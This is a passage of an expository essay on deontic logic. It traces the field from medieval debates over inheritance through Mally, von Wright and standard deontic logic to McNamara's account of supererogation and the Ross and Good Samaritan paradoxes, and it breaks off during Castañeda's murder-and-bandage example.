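# Deontic Logic: Stating Ideal and Obligatory Conduct, from Hilpinen's 1981 Collection to Norm-Based Systems

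## What is deontic logic and where did it come from?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. When people read a contract or argue over what a promise commits them to, they reason from what is obligatory to what else is obligatory and what is still allowed. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, which the historical survey *Deontic Logic* (Hilpinen and McNamara, 2012) translates as "what is binding" or "proper". Deontic logicians take some duties as given, from a moral code, a statute or the rules of a club, and work out what follows, without trying to settle which duties people really have.

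### The notation

Logicians write p, q and r for whole sentences and join them with a few connectives. ¬p means "not p", p & q means "p and q", p ∨ q means "p or q, or both", and p ↔ q means that p and q are either both true or both false. The conditional p → q is usually read "if p then q", but it is weaker than the English phrase. It is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false or q is true, even if the two sentences have nothing to do with each other. This property contributed to the failure of the first formal system of deontic logic, published in 1926.

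Most of the remaining concepts come from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. A sentence is necessary if it is true in every possible world and possible if it is true in at least one. The formula □p means "it is necessary that p". Possibility can be defined in terms of necessity, since p is possible when ¬p is not necessary.

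Deontic logic has three operators that behave in much the same way. O p means "it is obligatory that p", P p means "it is permitted that p", and F p means "it is forbidden that p". Any one of them suffices to define the other two. The usual choice is to start from O:

| Modal notion | Definition | Deontic notion | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| necessary | □p | obligatory | O p |
| possible | ¬□¬p | permitted | P p = ¬O¬p |
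| impossible | □¬p | forbidden | F p = O¬p |
| contingent | ¬□p & ¬□¬p | optional | ¬O p & ¬O¬p |

On this scheme, everything is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), in its revision of November 2026, notes that this division rests on the substantial assumption that p and ¬p are never both obligatory. Anyone who thinks duties can genuinely conflict must reject this assumption. The article also argues against calling optional things "indifferent", as many writers have. For example, buying dinner for a friend who lent you a car is optional, but it still matters whether you do it.

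Suppose you are obliged to return the car by noon. Then you are forbidden not to return it by noon, which is the same duty written with F. It also seems to follow that you are obliged to return the car. Because "you return the car by noon" and "you return the car" are different sentences, this second step needs a further principle, known as inheritance, which says that whatever logically follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. The principle seems harmless here, but logicians have disputed it since the Middle Ages.

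Your obligation to return the car does not imply that you will return it. Whatever is necessary is true, so □p implies p. But if O p implied p, no one could break an obligation, and the car may still be in your drive at one o'clock. The companion principle, "if p, then P p", also fails, since it would make everything that happens permissible. The standard account reads O p as "p is true in every ideal world", and the actual world need not be ideal.

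### Repentance and the sick father

The comparison between duty and necessity dates back to at least the tenth century in Islamic thought, according to the Stanford article. In Europe, Peter Abelard reversed the comparison in the twelfth century, defining the necessary as what nature demands and the impossible as what nature forbids. The fullest early treatment dates from the fourteenth century, but it was almost unknown until the historian of philosophy Simo Knuuttila described it in Risto Hilpinen's *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981).

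Knuuttila's main sources are two Englishmen, Robert Holcot and Roger Rosetus. (A Lyon edition of 1518 printed part of Rosetus's discussion under Holcot's name.) Both asked whether a basic rule of modal logic still holds when "obligatory" replaces "necessary". The modal rule lets one infer "if p is necessary, q is necessary" from "p implies q". Its deontic counterpart, called inheritance, lets one infer "if p is obligatory, q is obligatory" from the same premise.

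Holcot gave an argument for the principle that anyone obliged to do A is also obliged to do whatever A implies. Suppose that A implies B, and that Socrates is obliged to do A but not B. Then he may omit B. But if he omits B he also omits A, and so he breaks an obligation by doing something permitted. That seems absurd, so he must be obliged to do B.

Rosetus replied with counterexamples, some of them generations old. Anyone who repents of a sin is guilty of one, and a sinner ought to repent, but it would be perverse to conclude that the sinner ought to be guilty. Stephen Langton had used a similar example about willing around 1200: a man who wills to visit his sick father does not thereby will that his father be sick. Rosetus also saw why Holcot's argument fails. The duty to repent exists only because the person has already sinned, so someone who "omits" being guilty has no such duty and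 violates nothing by not repenting. As Knuuttila reads him, Rosetus held that Holcot's argument works only if no norms regulate what people should do after breaking other norms. Twentieth-century logicians had just as much trouble with duties of this kind.

Rosetus also asked when a conditional duty is reasonable. Suppose Socrates must cross a bridge if and only if he says something true, and he says "I shall not cross the bridge". If that is true, he is obliged to cross, but he cannot cross without making it false. Rosetus therefore required that meeting the condition leave the duty possible to perform. He also required that meeting the condition not automatically fulfil the duty. Knuuttila puts these restrictions into a modern formula, O(p → O q) & ¬O(p → q) & ◊(p & q), where ◊ means "it is possible that" and p → q means that q follows necessarily from p, which is stricter than the ordinary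 conditional. The two restrictions are in Rosetus, but the formula makes the medieval text look tidier than it can have been.

Knuuttila gives two reasons why deontic logic emerged in the fourteenth century and not earlier. The first is that a modern kind of modal logic had only just appeared. The second, which is more speculative, is that the understanding of "ought" changed. Knuuttila argues that in Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, "ought" mostly describes how a good person in fact lives, and a good person cannot act badly. Franciscan critics insisted that the will could always have chosen otherwise at the very moment of choosing. Ethics then becomes a set of rules that anyone can keep or break, and one can ask whether the rules are consistent. William of Ockham took this to an extreme by claiming that God could add to the divine law an obligation to violate all obligations, so that nobody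 could obey any rule without breaking another.

### Leibniz's good man

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the analogy explicit around 1670, in notes on natural law. He called the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden *iuris modalia*, "modalities of law", and held that what Aristotle and his interpreters had shown about the ordinary modalities also applies to them. He based this on his definitions of the three terms. According to Wolfgang Lenzen's article *Leibniz* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz defined the obligatory as what is necessary for the virtuous man as such, the permitted as what is possible for him, and the forbidden as what is impossible for him.

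These definitions imply that whatever is obligatory is permitted, because whatever is necessary for a good man is also possible for him. They also explain why duties can go unfulfilled, because other people may fail to do what a good man necessarily does. In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger arrived at very similar definitions.

Jeremy Bentham later planned a "logic of the will", but he did not work it out or notice the parallel between obligation and necessity. Neither Leibniz nor Bentham had much influence on later work. In a chapter of Hilpinen's collection, von Wright remarks that none of the founders of modern deontic logic seems to have known that Leibniz had anticipated their main idea.

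### Mally's system and Menger's proof

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally was the first person to write down axioms for "ought", in a 1926 book whose title means "The Basic Laws of Ought". Lokhorst and Goble (2004), in *Mally’s Deontic Logic*, quote his account of how the work began. In 1919 everybody was talking about self-determination, and Mally wanted a clear idea of what the word meant. This led him to the concept of ought. He considered it the basic concept of all ethics and thought it needed axioms before anything could be built on it.

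Mally read "A requires B" as A → O B, and adopted five principles:

1. If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C.
2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C together.
3. "A requires B" is equivalent to "it ought to be that if A then B".
4. Some state of affairs, U, is unconditionally obligatory.
5. U does not require its own negation.

In 1939 Karl Menger proved that these principles together imply A ↔ O A, which means that a thing ought to be the case exactly when it is the case. None of the principles looks outrageous by itself. A short version of the proof needs only principles 1, 4 and 5.

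Suppose first that A is true. Then U → A is true, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. A → O U is true for the same reason, since U is obligatory. So A requires U and U implies A, and by principle 1, A requires A. Since A is true, O A follows.

Now suppose that A is obligatory but false. Then A → ¬U is true because A is false, and U → O A is true because O A is true. So U requires A, and since A implies ¬U, U requires ¬U by principle 1, which principle 5 rules out. Hence whatever is obligatory is true.

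Menger concluded that the sign for "ought" was "superfluous in the sense that it may be cancelled or inserted" anywhere in a formula. Mally had noticed some strange theorems and defended them as laws of "correct willing", meaning willing in accordance with the facts. Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) report in *Mally's Deontic Logic* that almost all later deontic logicians have sided with Menger.

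The problem comes from combining principle 1 with the weak classical conditional. Hilpinen and McNamara show this with a bad-tempered dog called Brutus. If Brutus is outside, the gate ought to be closed. If the gate is closed, I am not afraid of Brutus. By Mally's principle, if Brutus is outside, I ought not to be afraid of him. But somebody may have left the gate open, in which case I have good reason to be afraid. The principle treats a duty as if someone had already carried it out. Lokhorst and Goble find two ways to repair the system. The first keeps the five principles but replaces the conditional with one that holds only when its two halves are really connected. The second keeps the classical conditional but revises principle 1 and the definition of "requires", which gives a system very close to the one that later became standard.

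### Von Wright's logic of acts

Modern deontic logic starts with a short paper that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in the journal *Mind* in 1951. In *Deontic Logic*, a reprint of that paper, von Wright (1957) takes permission as the undefined notion and credits the philosopher C. D. Broad with the word "deontic". The letters A and B name kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than sentences or particular acts. ¬A names the act that someone performs by not performing A.

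Most of the system depends on two principles. The principle of deontic distribution is that doing A or B is permitted if and only if A is permitted or B is permitted. The principle of permission is that for any act, either the act or its negation is permitted. Von Wright argued for the second principle from ordinary language, on the grounds that nobody would call the same act both obligatory and forbidden.

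Permission does not distribute over "not" as it does over "or". In a railway smoking compartment, for example, one may smoke and one may also refrain. In a non-smoking compartment, one may refrain but not smoke. So we cannot infer whether smoking is permitted from the fact that refraining is.

These pieces let von Wright test any formula of the system mechanically. One example is the claim that if A is obligatory, and doing A commits us to doing B, then B is obligatory. "Commits" here means that the act A → B is obligatory, that is, that doing A without B is forbidden. There are two ways of not doing B: doing A without B, and doing neither. The commitment forbids the first, and the duty to do A forbids the second. By distribution, not doing B is therefore forbidden, so B is obligatory.

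Von Wright also stated where the analogy with necessity stops. We cannot infer from the fact that somebody performs an act whether the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. He also did not accept as a truth of logic that a tautologous act, such as smoking or not smoking, is obligatory.

Von Wright applied the operators to names of acts, which limited what his system could express. "P A" is a sentence and not the name of an act, so one cannot put another operator in front of it to say that smoking ought to be permitted. One also cannot write p → O A for "if it is raining, you ought to close the window". Later logicians attached O to sentences instead, a change that Hilpinen and McNamara trace to Arthur Prior's work of 1955. They also made every logical truth obligatory. With those changes, von Wright's system became what is now called standard deontic logic. Von Wright never seems to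 have been quite comfortable with this, and thirty years later he still thought there might have been "good and serious reasons" against attaching O to sentences.

Hilpinen edited the two collections that mark the stages of this work. The first, *Deontic Logic* (1971), gathered papers that mostly treat deontic logic as a branch of modal logic, among them Kanger's "New Foundations for Ethical Theory" and Bengt Hansson's analysis of several rival systems. The 1981 sequel contains ten new papers, and all but Knuuttila's history concentrate on how obligation differs from necessity: it applies to what people do, can conflict with other obligations, and changes with time.

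## How is obligation represented as truth in ideal worlds?

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds the operator O and a few rules for it to ordinary propositional logic. The name already appeared in Hilpinen's 1971 collection. Hilpinen and McNamara warn that it is only a name, since most researchers probably think that at least one theorem of SDL is not a truth of logic on some prominent reading of O. Later logicians use SDL as the benchmark for their own systems.

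### The axioms and what follows from them

Every truth of propositional logic is a theorem of SDL. The rest of the system consists of two axioms and two rules:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q).
- D, or "no conflicts": O p → ¬O¬p.
- Modus ponens: if p and p → q are theorems, then q is a theorem.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem.

Permission and prohibition keep their usual definitions in terms of O.

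Axiom K lets us reason from one duty to another. If it is obligatory that you lock the car if you return it, and obligatory that you return it, then it is obligatory that you lock it. Axiom D is the assumption that duties never conflict.

Necessitation is the oddest of the four. Under this rule, it is obligatory that you either return the car or don't, which von Wright had refused to accept as a truth of logic. The rule differs little from von Wright's own system, where such trivialities are obligatory if anything is, so it excludes only a code that requires nothing. The Stanford article calls it a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of modal logics, and says few people have tried to defend it on its merits.

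Inheritance can be derived from necessitation and K, without a separate axiom. Suppose that q follows logically from p, so that p → q is a theorem. Then O(p → q) is a theorem by necessitation, and O p → O q is a theorem by K and modus ponens. Holcot defended this principle and Rosetus attacked it. Anyone who accepts Rosetus's counterexamples must give up K or necessitation.

In SDL, if p and q are each obligatory, then doing both is also obligatory. The formula p → (q → (p & q)) is a truth of propositional logic, so inheritance gives O p → O(q → (p & q)), and K then gives O p → (O q → O(p & q)). It follows that if p and ¬p were both obligatory, the contradiction p & ¬p would be too. Within SDL, then, ruling out conflicting obligations is equivalent to ruling out obligatory contradictions. McNamara (2021) points out in *Logics for Supererogation and Allied Normative Concepts* that these are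 still different claims. Almost all logics that allow conflicting duties still deny that a contradiction can be obligatory.

### A model with four worlds

The axioms tell us which formulas are theorems, but to see what would make O p true we need a model. A model of SDL has three parts. There is a set of possible worlds, an assignment of truth or falsity to each simple sentence in each world, and a relation that picks out, for every world u, the worlds that are ideal from the standpoint of u. (Many logicians write "acceptable" instead of "ideal".) The relation has to meet one condition, called seriality: from every world, at least one world is ideal. Then:

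- O p is true at u if p is true in every world that is ideal from u.
- P p is true at u if p is true in at least one world that is ideal from u.
- F p is true at u if p is true in no world that is ideal from u.

In the borrowed car example, let r be "you return the car by noon" and m be "you buy your friend a meal". There are four combinations of truth values, and we let w2 and w3 be the ideal worlds from every standpoint.

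| World | r (car back by noon) | m (meal) | Ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | false | false | no |
| w2 | true | true | yes |
| w3 | true | false | yes |
| w4 | false | true | no |

At w1, O r is true because r is true in both w2 and w3. But r is false at w1, so you have violated a duty. P m is true at w1 because m is true in w2, and P¬m is true because m is false in w3, so the meal is optional. A permitted act can also occur in a world that is not ideal. In w4 you buy the meal, which breaks no duty, but the car is still late.

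Seriality rules out conflicting duties. Suppose that O r and O¬r were both true at w1. Then r and ¬r would both be true in every world that is ideal from w1. Seriality guarantees at least one such world, but r and ¬r cannot both be true in the same world, so O r and O¬r cannot both be true at w1.

Without the seriality condition, there may be no world that is ideal from w1. In that case r is true in every ideal world, because there is no ideal world in which it is false. The same holds for ¬r and every other formula, so at w1 everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted. Dropping seriality is therefore not a good way to describe someone who has made two incompatible promises, since that person would also be obliged to do everything else, including robbing a bank.

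Hilpinen and McNamara describe another way to handle a world with no ideals. They count O p as true at u only if some world is ideal from u and p is true in all such worlds. If no world is ideal from u, nothing is obligatory at u, not even a logical truth, and everything is permitted. Conflicts remain impossible without any special condition on the models. The resulting system is slightly weaker than SDL and respects von Wright's doubts about trivial duties. *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* (2022) gets rid of trivial duties more drastically, by replacing possible worlds with "Leibnizian intensions", many of which, unlike worlds, are incomplete.

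The theorems of SDL are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every serial model, so one model in which a formula fails is enough to show that it is not a theorem. O(O p → p), which says roughly that obligations ought to be fulfilled, is not a theorem, although it sounds undeniable and holds in the model above. To see this, we can keep the same four worlds but change the relation so that only w3 is ideal from w1, and only w2 is ideal from each of w2, w3 and w4. The meal is now obligatory at w3, because you buy it in w2, but you don't buy it in w3. So O m → m is false at w3, and O(O m → m) is false at w1. A world can therefore be ideal from ours and still violate an obligation that holds in it. To exclude this, we have to add the condition that any world ideal from some world is also ideal from itself.

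### Obligation as a kind of necessity

Leibniz defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person. Anderson in 1956 and Kanger in 1957 used the same idea to define the obligation operator O instead of taking it as a basic symbol. Kanger let d stand for "all normative demands are met" and defined O p as □(d → p), meaning that necessarily, if all demands are met, then p. Anderson let s stand for "some demand has been violated" and defined O p as □(¬p → s). If s is ¬d, the two definitions are equivalent, because "if d then p" and "if not p then not d" are the same claim.

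The axioms of SDL become theorems given the usual rules for □ and just one further assumption, ◊d, that it is possible for all demands to be met. For K, suppose that d necessitates both p → q and p. Then d necessitates q. For D, suppose that d necessitates both p and ¬p. Then d is impossible, which contradicts ◊d. Necessitation is immediate, because a theorem is true whether or not d is.

Some results involve both obligation and necessity, so SDL cannot state them. One is O p → ◊p, a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". It holds because if d is possible and necessitates p, then p must be possible. Another is □(p → q) → (O p → O q), which extends inheritance from logical consequences to necessary consequences of any kind, and so will be even less acceptable to someone who already finds inheritance too strong.

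If □ means real necessity, so that whatever is necessary is true, the reduction also proves O(O p → p), which SDL does not. Suppose that d and O p are both true. O p means □(d → p), so d → p is true, and therefore p is true. So d necessitates O p → p, which is what O(O p → p) means. Hilpinen and McNamara conclude that SDL is too weak by the standards of Leibniz, Kanger and Anderson, who all had real necessity in mind.

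As an analysis of obligation, the definition looks circular. It eliminates O but keeps d, which means that all normative demands are met, and a demand here seems to be just an obligation. To know which worlds make d true, we would already have to know what is obligatory. The Stanford article raises this objection and considers some ways around it.

One option is to read d as "circumstances are ideal". If this means only that everyone's obligations are met, the definition is circular again. If it means that circumstances are ideal in every respect, then buying your friend a meal becomes obligatory, because you buy it in the best circumstances. Leibniz's definition has a similar problem. A reasonably good person might skip the meal, but it is less clear that a perfectly good person could.

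Anderson's original reading of s looks more promising. He took it to mean something like "the sanction has been invoked", and we don't need the concept of duty to say whether somebody has been punished. But people often break obligations without being punished. "Liable to punishment" fits the facts better, but if being liable means that others are permitted to punish you, the definition relies on permission, which is one of the notions it was supposed to define.

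Anderson also came to doubt the conditional in □(¬p → s), which makes every necessary truth obligatory because a conditional with an impossible "if" part is always true. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) sets out the system that Anderson proposed in 1967. It uses a "relevant" conditional, which requires a real connection between its two halves, and a constant V that means "the violation" or "the bad thing". This solves the problem with the conditional, but V needs explaining as much as d did.

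The reduction works well as a translation and lets logicians answer questions about O with ordinary modal logic, so I would not call it a failure.

### "Must", "ought" and the best

The four-world model has two ideal worlds, and w2, in which you buy the meal, is surely the better one. If "ideal" meant "best", only w2 would count, and buying the meal would be obligatory. Because "ideal world" can be misread this way, McNamara prefers "acceptable". The formal system needs a set of worlds and is the same whichever set is chosen, but the choice determines what O means.

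McNamara argues that English has a different word for each choice. What you *must* do is what you do in all the acceptable worlds, and what you *ought* to do is what you do in the best of them. If I tell you that you ought to take the next exit, you will assume that some other exit would also do. If there was no other, you can fairly complain that I should have said "must". Replacing "must" with "ought to" on a restaurant sign that reads "Employees must wash their hands" would turn a job requirement into advice. The same difference appears where no duties are involved. A card player who has kept track of the deck might say that the next card must be a spade or a club, and that it ought to be a spade but need not be.

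This is a problem for the common reading of O as "it ought to be that". The sentence "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but SDL makes it a contradiction. If p is "you attend", then "you can skip" is P¬p, which amounts to ¬O p, and the whole sentence becomes ¬O p & O p. So if O means "must", SDL cannot express "ought", and if O means "ought", ¬O¬p no longer means "permitted". One could reply that "ought" is ambiguous and sometimes just means "must". Hilpinen and McNamara answer that the other sense would still need a place in the logic, which seems right.

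### Beyond the call of duty

Acts beyond the call of duty, which philosophers call supererogatory, cause a related problem. The modern discussion goes back to J. O. Urmson's 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes". McNamara's *Doing Well Enough* (1996) gives the example of a mailwoman who finds an infant trapped in a burning building. The fire is so dangerous that not even the firefighters are obliged to go in. She goes in anyway, drops the child to safety from a window, and suffers severe burns. Her rescue is neither obligatory nor forbidden, so SDL classifies it as optional, the same category as trivial choices such as which socks to wear.

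McNamara thinks the division of acts into obligatory, *indifferent* and forbidden excludes heroism. Many defenders of supererogation had instead rejected the old division into obligatory, optional and forbidden. People had confused the two because they used "indifferent" as a name for the optional. The old division does not exclude heroism, but it is too coarse.

It isn't enough to add an operator for indifference and define supererogatory acts as those that are optional but not indifferent. If doing something is optional, then so is not doing it, and the same is true of indifference. On this definition, if rescuing the infant is supererogatory, then so is leaving it in the fire.

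The missing concept is a minimum, as in "the least you could have done was call". Suppose you have promised to contact someone, and you can write or visit but don't have time for both. Visiting is better. The least you can do is write, yet writing is not obligatory, since you may visit instead. Going beyond duty also cannot be defined as doing something in addition to what duty requires. Every way of keeping your promise involves details that duty does not require, so by that definition everyone who did their duty would also go beyond it.

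McNamara's solution keeps the acceptable worlds of SDL and ranks them against each other. Suppose you have to give a colleague some delicate news, and you can email, phone or go in person. All three are permissible, but the more personal options are better.

| Expression | When it is true | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| you must do p | p holds in all acceptable worlds | giving the news |
| you ought to do p | p holds in all the highest-ranked acceptable worlds | going in person |
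| the least you can do involves p | p holds in all the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds | emailing |
| p is beyond the call | p holds in some acceptable world, but in none of the lowest-ranked ones | phoning; going in person |
| p is permissibly suboptimal | p holds in some acceptable world, but in none of the highest-ranked ones | emailing; phoning |
| p is indifferent | every level contains worlds with p and worlds without p | wearing black socks |

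Phoning goes beyond the call of duty but is still suboptimal, so an act can exceed duty without being the best option available. The formal definitions don't require a highest or lowest level. "You ought to do p" is true if p holds in some acceptable world and in every acceptable world ranked at least as high as that one, which still makes sense if the options keep getting better without end.

In this scheme, whatever you must do you also ought to do, but not the other way round. Yet "must", "ought" and "the least you can do" each obey exactly the axioms of SDL. This helps explain how logicians could confuse "must" and "ought" for so long, because the difference doesn't show in formulas that contain only one of them. "Beyond the call", by contrast, does not obey inheritance. Helping a stranger may be beyond the call, and it implies helping someone. But if you are obliged to help your spouse,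 helping someone may be no more than your duty.

The ranking does not determine which worlds are acceptable. McNamara's 2021 chapter suggests that acceptability and ranking might depend on different standards. For example, justice might determine which worlds are acceptable, while social welfare ranks the acceptable ones. An unjust world would then be unacceptable however much welfare it contained, and "ought" would pick out the best of the acceptable options, which might not have the most welfare overall.

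This repair is conservative because O still means truth in every world of a set. Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, argues that this idea causes SDL's paradoxes and that logicians should give it up. He proposes starting from a preference relation and the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is also permitted. McNamara's scheme does not block inheritance for "must", so anyone who rejects inheritance has reason to look for a more radical change like Hansson's.

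McNamara's basic scheme also leaves out praise and blame. If you deliver the bad news in person because you want to watch your colleague suffer, you have still done more than the minimum, but you hardly deserve credit. Many philosophers hold that a supererogatory act must be praiseworthy, and on that view "beyond the call" in the table is not quite supererogation. McNamara adds a separate ranking of propositions by how well they reflect on the person. Logical truths reflect neither well nor badly on anyone, so they mark the zero point. Praiseworthy propositions rank above them and blameworthy ones below.

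## What did Hilpinen's 1981 collection change?

The comparison with necessity gave deontic logic its axioms and models, but it also produced theorems that sound false. In the preface to *New Studies in Deontic Logic*, Hilpinen suggests that these "paradoxes" may be evidence that obligation is a different sort of notion from necessity. Norms usually concern what people do, whereas anything can be necessary. Unlike necessities, obligations seem able to conflict. Obligation also seems to depend on time, because people who use "ought" to guide conduct are concerned with what someone can still do. Von Wright, Castañeda and Makinson took up the point about action. Alchourrón and Bulygin, Alchourrón and Makinson, and Schotch and Jennings took up conflict. Thomason took up time, as did Åqvist and Hoepelman.

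Critics had made all these complaints before, but Hilpinen organised a book around them. The first chapter is by von Wright, who had revived the comparison in 1951 and now doubted much of it.

### Von Wright's doubts

Von Wright rebuilds the standard system in three stages, which makes it easier to see what each one assumes.

| System | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Propositional logic, the axiom P(p ∨ q) ↔ (P p ∨ P q), and a rule that provably equivalent formulas can replace each other after O, P or F |
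| Classical | The minimal system plus O p → ¬F p: nothing obligatory is forbidden |
| Standard | The classical system, but with operators that apply to propositions instead of kinds of act, and with the rule of necessitation |

The classical system, from 1951, adds the "no conflicts" principle as an axiom, which von Wright calls Bentham's Law. The minimal system does not rule out conflicts, but a single conflict makes everything forbidden. If p and ¬p are both obligatory, then neither is permitted, so by the minimal system's axiom "p or ¬p" is not permitted either. If some other act q were permitted, "q, or p or ¬p" would be permitted too. But that is equivalent to "p or ¬p", so q cannot be permitted.

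The step to the standard system, which reads p as a proposition, made it possible to express a violation as O p & ¬p. According to a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can't write this formula in the 1951 system, because there p names a kind of act and ¬p does not state that anyone failed to do it. Von Wright soon adopted the propositional reading but continued to have doubts about it, and in 1981 he wondered whether there were good reasons even against the step from the minimal to the classical system. According to Goranko (2020), he struggled with such questions for over fifty years and changed his mind more than once.

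Von Wright doubted three supposed parallels with modal logic. The first is that the main notions can each be used to define the others. "Obligatory" and "forbidden" do seem to define each other, but he was not sure that "permitted" means only "not forbidden", and legal philosophers were still divided on the question. He also worried about treating an omission as simply the negation of an act, since a person can only omit something they could have done. Someone who sits reading while the bath overflows omits to turn off the tap, but a neighbour who is away on holiday does not, even though the neighbour doesn't turn it off either.

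The second parallel is how the operators distribute over "and" and "or". A conjunction is necessary exactly when both its parts are, and the same holds for obligation in SDL. Von Wright questions the step from O(p & q) to O p, because the best-known paradoxes depend on it. He also questions the matching law for permission, that a disjunction is permitted exactly when at least one of its parts is, since a person who may work or relax may normally choose either.

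The third parallel is in the rules of inference. Von Wright calls the deontic version of necessitation "sheer nonsense" and guesses that logicians put up with it for the sake of elegance.

These doubts stem from the difference between what ought to *be* and what someone ought to *do*. "It is permitted that everyone smokes" allows a state of affairs in which everyone smokes, perhaps all at once, whereas "Everyone is permitted to smoke" gives each person permission to smoke. SDL is built for sentences of the first kind, but von Wright had wanted a logic for the second.

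### Three ways to apply a norm

Von Wright thinks that deontic logicians need to distinguish three uses of deontic words. We can call a particular act forbidden, such as Brutus's murder of Caesar, or a kind of act, such as murder. We can also put "it ought to be that" in front of a sentence about what a certain person does on a certain occasion. He also thinks that the status of particular acts depends on the status of kinds. A particular act is forbidden if it belongs to at least one forbidden kind, and obligatory if it belongs to a kind that it is forbidden to omit.

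On these definitions, one act can be both obligatory and forbidden. In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows to sacrifice the first being he meets on his way home, and meets his daughter. Killing her would be obligatory because it keeps a promise to God, and forbidden because it is homicide. The act has both features, so there is no contradiction. A code that forbids both doing and omitting a kind of act is worse, since anyone in a position to act will break it either way. Von Wright still calls such a code irrational but not logically impossible, which makes axiom D of SDL a demand on lawgivers.

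Prohibition and permission also differ in how they apply to particular acts. If a kind of act is forbidden, every act of that kind is forbidden. But a particular act of a permitted kind may still be forbidden because of how someone does it or what it leads to. For example, you may be permitted to open a window but forbidden to do so by throwing a brick through it.

SDL belongs to the third use. Von Wright suggests reading its O p as "p must be the case if some end is to be met." This is the idea behind Kanger's and Anderson's definitions, and it justifies the usual axioms. But he concludes that SDL is then closer to a logic of what Kant called hypothetical imperatives, which are instructions for what to do if you want a certain result, and is not really a logic of norms.

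### Three paradoxes with one root

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the first of the three in 1941. If you ought to mail a letter, then by inheritance you ought to mail it or burn it, because "you mail it" implies "you mail it or burn it". This looks like an obligation you could fulfil by burning the letter. Hilpinen and McNamara imagine someone who burns it offering the excuse that they at least did one of the things they were obliged to do.

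The paradox of derived obligation concerns von Wright's 1951 reading of O(p → q) as "doing p commits us to doing q". Let s be "you steal the goods" and g be "you set fire to the shop", and suppose that stealing is forbidden (O¬s). A conditional with a false first half is true, so ¬s implies s → g, and by inheritance O¬s implies O(s → g). On this reading, stealing commits you to arson, and by the same argument to anything else. This is Ross's paradox in another form, because s → g is equivalent to ¬s ∨ g.

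Arthur Prior published the Good Samaritan paradox in 1958. Let r be "someone has robbed Smith" and h be "Jones helps Smith". Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed, and the obvious formula for this is O(h & r). But h & r implies r, so O r follows, and it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith. Prior stated the paradox in terms of prohibition. Helping a robbery victim implies that there has been a robbery, and robbery is forbidden, so the help is forbidden too. In later versions, which need only one person, the same reasoning forbids a victim to help herself and a robber to repent.

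Stephen Langton's example of the sick father is an early problem similar to the Good Samaritan paradox. Hilpinen and McNamara restate it with "ought" in place of willing. A man ought to visit his sick father, but it does not follow that the father ought to be sick. Falling ill breaks no duty, so the problem isn't only about what to do after wrongdoing.

Von Wright traces all three paradoxes to the principle O(p & q) → O p, or to its counterpart for permission, P p → P(p ∨ q). The Samaritan uses the first of these directly, by dropping a conjunct. Ross's example adds a disjunct, which looks like a different move. But each move yields the other as long as equivalent formulas can replace each other:

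- p is equivalent to p & (p ∨ q). So if O p is true, O(p & (p ∨ q)) is true, and dropping the first conjunct gives O(p ∨ q).
- p is equivalent to (p & q) ∨ p. So if O(p & q) is true, adding p as a disjunct gives O((p & q) ∨ p), which is equivalent to O p.

Both inferences are cases of inheritance. They are also valid in von Wright's minimal system, so replacing SDL with that earlier system would not block them.

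### In defence of inheritance

In their introduction to the 1971 collection, Dagfinn Føllesdal and Hilpinen defended inheritance. According to the Stanford article, they blamed Ross's paradox on an elementary confusion. On the ideal-world reading, O(m ∨ b) means that in every ideal world you mail the letter or burn it. This is true if you mail it in all of them, even if you burn it in none. So the formula does not imply that burning is permitted, and if you burn the letter, you have still broken your duty to mail it.

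But the conclusion still sounds wrong, and Castañeda explains this by how people normally talk. Few people would say "do A, therefore do A or B", but few would say "the letter is in the drawer, so it is in the drawer or on the moon" either, although that inference is valid. A speaker who knows the stronger claim has no reason to offer the weaker one. Castañeda adds that we should consider a person's obligations together. If you ought to mail the letter, and you also ought to mail it or burn it, you can meet both obligations only by mailing it.

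He also tries to refute the paradox outright. If it were wrong to infer from "you ought to publish" that you ought to publish or burn your papers, he argues, it would be just as wrong to infer that you ought to publish or *not* burn them. But the two conclusions together are equivalent to "you ought to publish", which nobody finds paradoxical. This argument relies on inheritance to derive the two disjunctive obligations from "you ought to publish", so anyone who rejects inheritance will deny the equivalence.

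The explanation from normal speech works well for Ross's letter but badly for the Samaritan, because "It ought to be that someone has robbed Smith" is false, not just unhelpful. A defender of inheritance must therefore reject the premise, O(h & r). It means that in every ideal world someone has robbed Smith and Jones helps him, which no sane moral code implies. We meant that, *given* the robbery, Jones ought to help. Hilpinen and McNamara cite both Castañeda and James Tomberlin for the view that the Samaritan is really a puzzle about conditional obligation. The same reply works for Langton, since a man ought to visit his father if his father is sick. I find this convincing, but it only helps if we have a good account of conditional obligation, which SDL does not supply.

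### Castañeda on what is prescribed and what is given

Castañeda had a more ambitious answer, which he said would solve all the paradoxes "in one fell swoop". In his version of the Good Samaritan paradox, Arthur has a duty to bandage his employer, Jones, today, and he will murder Jones a week from now.

1. Arthur ought to bandage the man he will murder in a week.
2. If Arthur bandages the man he will murder in a week, he will murder a man in a week.
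3. By inheritance, Arthur ought to murder a man in a week.

Some logicians had tried to block the Good Samaritan paradox by limiting inheritance to the acts of a single person, or to future acts. Neither restriction helps here, because both acts are Arthur's and the murder is still in the future.

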